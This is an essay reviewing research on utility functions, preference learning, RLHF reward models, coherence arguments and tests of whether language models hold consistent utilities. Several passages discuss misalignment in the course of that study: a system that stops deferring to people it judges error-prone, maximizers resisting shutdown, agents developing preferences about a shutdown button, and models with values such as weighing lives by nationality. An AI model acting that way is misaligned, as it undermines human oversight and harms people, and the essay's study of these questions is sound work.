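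One can choose between the explanations by using a "normative assumption", a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what a third person wants. For example, assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want rules out the explanation that the woman is anti-rational.

Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she calls when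 she expects to win or when she expects to lose, but they would still need to know which brain activity represents winning. Sotala's theory could supply a similar assumption, that good and bad feelings indicate what matters to a person.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much such assumptions help. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned perfectly and five had a bias, such as impatience or overconfidence. The other six were noisy versions of these, which usually but not always took the better action. Each method had to infer the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. A perfect planner then acted on the inferred rewards, and the method's score was the true reward the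 planner collected, as a share of the maximum possible.

| What the system does about the demonstrator's planning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes that it is perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumes that it is rational apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Learns it from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns it together with the rewards, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learns it together with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% |

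The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without an assumption that the demonstrator is roughly rational, the method inferred rewards that were almost useless. But when Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it correctly predicted a perfect demonstrator's next move 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% when it started from the near-rational assumption. Mattnewport had defended utility functions in 2010 by arguing that they predict behaviour well, but here the version that predicted better was far worse at inferring what the demonstrator wanted.

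The experiment is less encouraging about learning biases than the averages suggest. The learned planners were neural networks, which plan imprecisely, and they scored about 87% when the demonstrator was perfect, compared with 98.1% for an exact planner. The exact planner also did well with biased demonstrators if they were not noisy, but it scored only 8.7% when an otherwise perfect demonstrator made random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers need a middle way between learning everything from data and building in what psychologists know. They used no human demonstrators, whose biases probably vary by task.

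### Reward models and the case against preferences

Approximate models of what people want have nevertheless proved very useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers from a language model, and developers fit a "reward model" that gives higher scores to the answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. OpenAI and Anthropic used this method to make their models more helpful and better at following instructions.

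The usual reward model is the logit model, which gives each answer a score u. The probability that someone picks answer A over answer B is then 1/(1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)))). Developers can train a good assistant with these scores without believing that they exist in anyone's head.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) are the most thorough critics of the approach, but they accept much of this defence in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. In narrow contexts, such as buying groceries or planning a journey, people usually know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. A single score can then represent their preferences, and a system confined to that context can do only limited damage if the score is slightly wrong.

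They object to extending the method to an assistant that helps someone with everything, over many years. A reward that depends only on the present state of the world cannot easily express the value of keeping a promise, because that depends on what someone said earlier. People also face choices that they cannot reduce to one scale, such as whether to stay in a democracy where they are at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Another difficulty is that preferences change. When people change their minds because they have learned something, a system can try to act on their better-informed preferences, but when they simply come to care about different things, as John Doe would at either of his two colleges, neither set of preferences is better informed.

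Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target because people construct them from values and reasons. They argue that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role, negotiated and agreed on by the people it affects. Under such norms, a general assistant should admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, let the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. They point out that RLHF already works partly in this way, because the people who compare answers usually judge which one is more helpful or less harmful rather than reporting what they would like for themselves.

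This is a good description of current practice, but the assistant still has to learn what each user wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it do so by assuming people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This assumption excludes people who work hard to defeat their own aims, so it may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It is also close to the bounded-agent reading that Sotala raised against his own post in 2010.

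### Options that people cannot rank

Norms can conflict as well. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) objects that an assistant's role may require it to choose between options that nobody can rank, and that existing systems cannot recognize when they face such a choice. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The standard test is to improve one of them slightly. Someone who is indifferent between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona because they are equally good should choose Lisbon if it becomes ten euros cheaper. If they still have no preference, the two holidays were not equally good to begin with.

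The logit model cannot represent someone who chooses at random between trips to Lisbon and Barcelona, still does so when the Lisbon trip is discounted, but always prefers the discounted Lisbon trip to the full-price one. The model gives equal scores to options that a person chooses between at random, so both Lisbon trips must have the same score as Barcelona. It therefore wrongly predicts that the person would also choose at random between the two Lisbon trips.

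Developers often make this worse by requiring people to pick one of two answers during data collection. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a system that learns from the choices, since they may choose differently on different occasions.

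This affects safety because an AI system has less reason to let people overrule it if it thinks they make mistakes. Suppose a system believes a plan has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to someone and a 10% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without asking has an expected utility of 8. Letting the person decide has an expected utility of 9 if they always judge correctly, but only 6 if they are wrong three times in ten. A system that mistakes someone's inability to compare two options for poor judgement may therefore stop asking. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should drop the assumption that people can rank every pair of options, and build systems that track their own uncertainty about what people want.

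Wang doubts that letting people answer "I can't compare these" would work on a large scale, because respondents would have to tell whether they find two options incomparable, find them equal, or are merely unsure. Slightly improving one option could help separate the first two cases, as in the Lisbon example, but someone who is unsure may also ignore a ten-euro discount. Other researchers have proposed response times as extra evidence, but people can also be slow to choose between equal options.

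Wang proposes giving a system several reward models that weight the person's aims slightly differently, and treating a choice as hard when the models rank the options differently. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 5 and 8. A model that gives cost a weight of 0.55 puts Lisbon ahead by 6.65 to 6.35, and one that gives it 0.45 puts Barcelona ahead by the same margin. The rankings still differ if Lisbon's cost score rises to 8.2, but both models rank Lisbon first if it rises to 9. The system behaves like a person who ignores a small discount and responds to a large one. Wang has not tested the idea, and someone would still have to decide which weights are reasonable.

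Most of the field has not yet taken up these questions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that the majority do not define values and use preferences as a substitute. Sotala had complained of the same omission ten years earlier. The sample probably somewhat exaggerates how common the omission is, because every paper in it cites at least one of four influential works, most of them about training systems on human preferences. Smart and colleagues also describe a move towards having language models judge answers instead of people. This avoids collecting inconsistent human choices, but it gives people fewer opportunities to contest the values that a system learns.

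## Must capable agents maximize utility? The debate from 2018 to 2026

When Sotala granted in 2010 that utility functions suit AI, he had in mind a machine whose designers want it to be predictable. But a capable machine might also end up with a utility function whether or not its designers want one. That would be worrying, because a powerful system that maximizes even a slightly wrong utility function might gather resources and resist being switched off. However, the commenter in 2014 suggested that people could do without complete preferences, and the same might be true of machines.

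### The coherence argument

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that capable agents will look like utility maximizers. He starts with circular preferences and then extends the idea to budgeting. A hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He could spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves about a hundred. If he funds only the transplant, he has made a mistake, because he could have saved 103 people instead of one for $890,000 less.

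To avoid every mistake of this kind, Robert has to behave as if a life had one price, accepting options that cost less per life and refusing those that cost more. (The rule is only approximate when an option costs more than he has left.) He doesn't need to have a price in mind, or to care about money at all.

The same reasoning applies to agents that want several things. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples and another orange for three, and finishes with five apples and one orange. She would have done better to keep what she had, however much she likes oranges. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because another available strategy does strictly better. If no set of relative values can explain Alice's trades, she could have rearranged them and ended up with more fruit. A utility function is a consistent set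 of such values. Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning about bets to get to probabilities and expected utility.

He admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But people would probably not notice the mistakes a far more intelligent machine still made, so to them it might as well have coherent preferences.

### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah, who later ran the experiment with simulated demonstrators, agreed that a superintelligent machine would look like an expected utility maximizer. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he argued that we can infer almost nothing from this about what it would do. His argument has the same form as timtyler's wrapper, with utilities that depend on the whole history of the world, but Shah uses it against people who expect AI to be a dangerous maximizer. A robot that only twitches maximizes such a function,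 and nobody can exploit it because losing resources wouldn't lower its utility.

The theorem rules out more behaviour when outcomes are states of the world at one moment, such as how much fruit Alice is holding. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI would care only about such states, and people don't. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), mentions travellers who pay an airline and end up back at home. They don't mind returning to where they started, and neither does the couple who undress and dress again every evening.

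Shah concluded that anyone who expects an AI to have goals needs a further reason, such as that people are likely to build it that way. Grace replied that the pressure towards coherence still changes the behaviour of an agent that already has real preferences. Others argue that training should remove odd preferences about histories, because developers usually reward a system for its results, and a system that runs in circles gets poor results.

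In 2026 a commenter on Shah's post presented the argument from training as a refutation. Another replied that the argument supplies the premise Shah had said was missing, that the agent cares about outcomes. The second commenter is right. The argument may be a strong reason to expect goal-directed AI, but it relies on facts about how people build AI, which no coherence theorem provides.

### Preferences with gaps

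A separate objection concerns the completeness axiom. Suppose an agent contains two subagents, which are parts with their own goals. One cares about pay and the other about free time. They score three jobs as follows.

| Job | Score for pay | Score for free time |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 2 | 0 |

The agent prefers one job to another only if switching to it leaves neither subagent worse off, so it prefers X to Z. It has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and Z, because in each case one subagent would gain and the other would lose.

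No utility function fits these preferences. If "no preference" meant that two jobs were equally good, then X would have the same utility as Y, and Y the same as Z. X and Z would then be equal too, but the agent prefers X to Z.

These gaps can leave an agent worse off. If it accepts any swap it doesn't dislike, it could trade job X for job Y and then Y for Z, even though both subagents consider Z worse than X. Coherence arguments seem to imply that a capable agent would close the gaps to prevent this.

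In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth described a way to avoid the loss without closing the gaps. Each subagent can veto a swap, so the agent keeps what it has unless a change suits both. The pay subagent blocks the move from X to Y, so the agent never reaches Z. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite number of options. His main real-world example was a financial market, which has no utility function even though each trader may have one, because what the market will accept depends on how wealth is currently distributed among the traders.

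The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a different solution in 2023. His agent has no vetoes and may well trade X for Y, but it never takes an option it considers worse than one it has already given up. After giving up X, it therefore refuses Z, which it considers worse than X. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred Z to Y. Thornley shows that the agent can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences if it knows which swaps are coming, can plan ahead, and the preferences it does have are consistent.

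Thornley also argued more broadly that the theorems cited for the coherence argument do not support it. The VNM theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which is also often cited, does involve them, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Dutch book arguments about probability constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Even the most careful money pumps for the other three axioms, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published in 2022, assume completeness.

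### Would an agent fill the gaps?

Shah objected to Thornley's claim that there are no coherence theorems. He gave a short proof that an agent's preferences cannot be circular if nobody can money-pump it, and said that a plain-English summary of a theorem need not list every assumption. He also thought that the doubt about completeness repeated his own point from 2018. Thornley answered that an agent without circular preferences may still have no utility function. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics but not on whether anyone had made a serious mistake. Thornley's complaint seems fair, because a reader who never hears about completeness will think the argument proves more than it does.

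Wentworth himself gave a more serious reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), where he withdrew his claim after Nate Soares of MIRI persuaded him it was wrong. The committee's vetoes prevent losses but also block gains. Suppose that half the time the agent has Z and can swap it for Y, and half the time it has Y and can swap it for X. The pay subagent vetoes the first swap and the free-time subagent vetoes the second, so each scores 1.5 on average. If both give up these vetoes, the agent ends up with Y half the time and X half the time, and each subagent averages 2.

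Both subagents would therefore gain by agreeing in advance to allow the swaps. The agent would then rank X above Y and Y above Z, which is an ordinary utility function. If one swap comes up more often than the other, the subagents can allow it only some of the time, so the agent ends up with Y as often as before. Thornley's agent is also free to make both swaps, but if it reliably did, it too would behave as if it ranked the three jobs.

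Wentworth presents this as an intuitive sketch and lists its weak points. For example, it assumes that the subagents expect the same offers, and that they look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. A commenter raised another difficulty. Before he has children, a man might be equally happy with any of the children he could have. Once he is a father, he would refuse to exchange his child for a different one plus a reward. From his earlier point of view he is turning down a free gain, so by Wentworth's reasoning he should change himself in advance into someone who would accept. Most people would probably not want to make that change, and it is hard to see this as irrational.

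The dispute matters for safety because Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences so that people can shut them down. Such an agent would have preferences among futures in which someone presses the shutdown button, and among futures in which nobody does, but no preference between a future of one kind and a future of the other. It would then have no reason to spend resources on protecting the button or disabling it. If Wentworth is right, the agent would have an incentive to fill in the missing preferences, and it might develop a preference about whether the button is pressed. The proposal therefore needs a form of training that keeps the agent's preferences incomplete.

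### Sotala on subagents

Wentworth thought a committee described people better than a single utility function does. Sotala had been developing a similar view from psychology, and in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) he asks how a mind made of parts with different goals can behave as sensibly as it does. Most people in developed countries survive into old age and typically raise children. They also usually adopt a quicker order for doing chores when someone points it out. Sotala uses "coherence" to mean, roughly, switching to a better strategy on learning that it exists, which is a much looser standard than the four axioms.

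Sotala draws on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, to help explain why people sometimes keep doing things that they know are bad for them. It describes some subagents as "protectors", which override a person's plans to prevent a repeat of something terrible. Sotala's example is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. As an adult he agrees to everything and has no time for himself, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for favours. When that fails, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse.

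The other part comes from neuroscience. In one model, different systems in the brain send competing bids to the basal ganglia, a region that helps to select actions, and a strong bid suppresses the others until one action wins. When someone is bored, a habit may bid for looking at their phone while a slower planning system bids for letting their mind wander. Akrasia, or weakness of will, is then a disagreement among subagents. This explains why an addict who wants to quit still takes the drug, which Sotala's 2016 theory couldn't. The model also resembles decision field theory, in which competing preferences build up until one reaches a threshold.

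Sotala writes that the strength of a bid reflects how likely an action is to be the best one, and that the brain gives extra weight to bids about important matters such as survival. He calls the result "an implicit expected utility calculation", which is close to what the 2010 post had rejected.

This retreat is smaller than it sounds. In Sotala's account, evolution and culture set the weights in ways that favour genetic fitness on average, so the weights don't measure what the person values. They also change with the situation. An AI that could read them all could predict much of what Eric will do, but it still wouldn't know whether he would want to keep his protectors. Sotala does give up the idea, easy to take from the 2010 post, that inconsistency is the main thing to explain about people.

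A weakness of Sotala's account is that, like timtyler's wrapper, it fits any behaviour. He treats the winning bid as the system's overall judgement, so someone who cannot stop looking at their phone still counts as doing what the system judges best. The account is more informative about when people can change. Sotala expects them to succeed when the new habit is clearly better, no powerful protector opposes it, and they have enough slack in their lives to try it. He quotes research in which chronically stressed rats kept up habits even after the value of the outcome had changed, which is consistent with the last condition.

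Sotala's essay also suggests why people might not fill the gaps in their preferences as Wentworth's committee would. He quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who once stayed awake to work by imagining that a rival was about to solve the same problem. Minsky thought people need such tricks because no part of the mind can simply switch off another, and he observed that people often break bargains with themselves. Wentworth's subagents gain from an agreement only if they keep it. Human subagents may be unable to, so people's preferences could stay incomplete even when completing them would benefit every subagent.

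### Do language models have utility functions?

Large language models provide a test of these ideas, because nobody writes a utility function into them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers asked repeatedly, in both orders, and then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a spread σ, so that

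P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the utilities into a probability.

The larger the model, the better this formula fitted its choices. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

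Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems as they grow, and some of the values they found are disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

One of their results suggests that models don't maximize consistently. When models chose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum up to 60 months later, hyperbolic discounting described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. A model that reapplied the same discount curve each day would reverse its plans, like the person who means to wait for $110 and then takes the $100.

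The forced choices also make gaps in preferences hard to detect. If the agent with the three jobs had to answer A or B and picked at random when it had no preference, it would always choose X over Z and split evenly on the other two pairs. The formula can reproduce this almost exactly by giving Y a middling average utility and an enormous spread, so a good fit does not show that preferences are complete. Larger models gave more decisive answers, which suggests that they have fewer such gaps, but a model that cannot decline may also settle on an arbitrary answer.

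Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute the idea of a single utility function. They asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, isotope half-lives, and people a runaway car might kill. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. In almost every combination of model and task, the inconsistencies were too large to be random noise around one ranking, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same.

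Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them each time it answers. Assuming several rankings often predicted new choices better than assuming one. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

Some of the extra rankings reflect factual confusion rather than different values. DeepSeek-R1, for example, placed Denver third by population in some of its rankings and forty-first in the main one. The seven models were also small, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and Mazeika and colleagues had found that smaller models are less coherent.

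Other tests from 2026 give a mixed picture:

- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure from *Utility Engineering* with seven newer models and questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices that the researchers had held back. But it also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.
- Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numbers, such as how much a given person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. Here the models were judging someone else's preferences, which is what an AI assistant has to do.
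- *Do large language models rank moral values* (2026) used 12 sets of moral dilemmas that varied in severity and order. No model was consistent in all 12, although most choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. The study found little evidence that models switch between several rankings, which counts against the parliament.

A utility function therefore summarizes a large model's choices between two outcomes well, but is much less reliable for predicting the amounts a model will name or what it will do.

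It is hard to say whether this makes models more coherent than people, because none of these tests gave the same questions to models and to individual humans. Chawla and colleagues analysed human answers to the car dilemmas and found an effective number of 2.6 rankings, but those answers came from many people, who may have disagreed with each other. Truly circular choices seem rare in both people and the largest models. People also name prices that conflict with their choices, and the models in Ford and colleagues' test similarly gave inconsistent numbers. On this evidence, the largest models look roughly as coherent as people, and the smaller ones probably less so.

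In 2010, Sotala contrasted humans with an AI designed to be consistent. Today's language models weaken that contrast, because developers trained them on human writing and human judgements, and they are inconsistent in some of the same ways as people. His warning about mistaking a utility function for a description of a person now applies to these models as well. It may apply less to their successors, if training on long tasks rewards consistency as strongly as Shah's critics expect.
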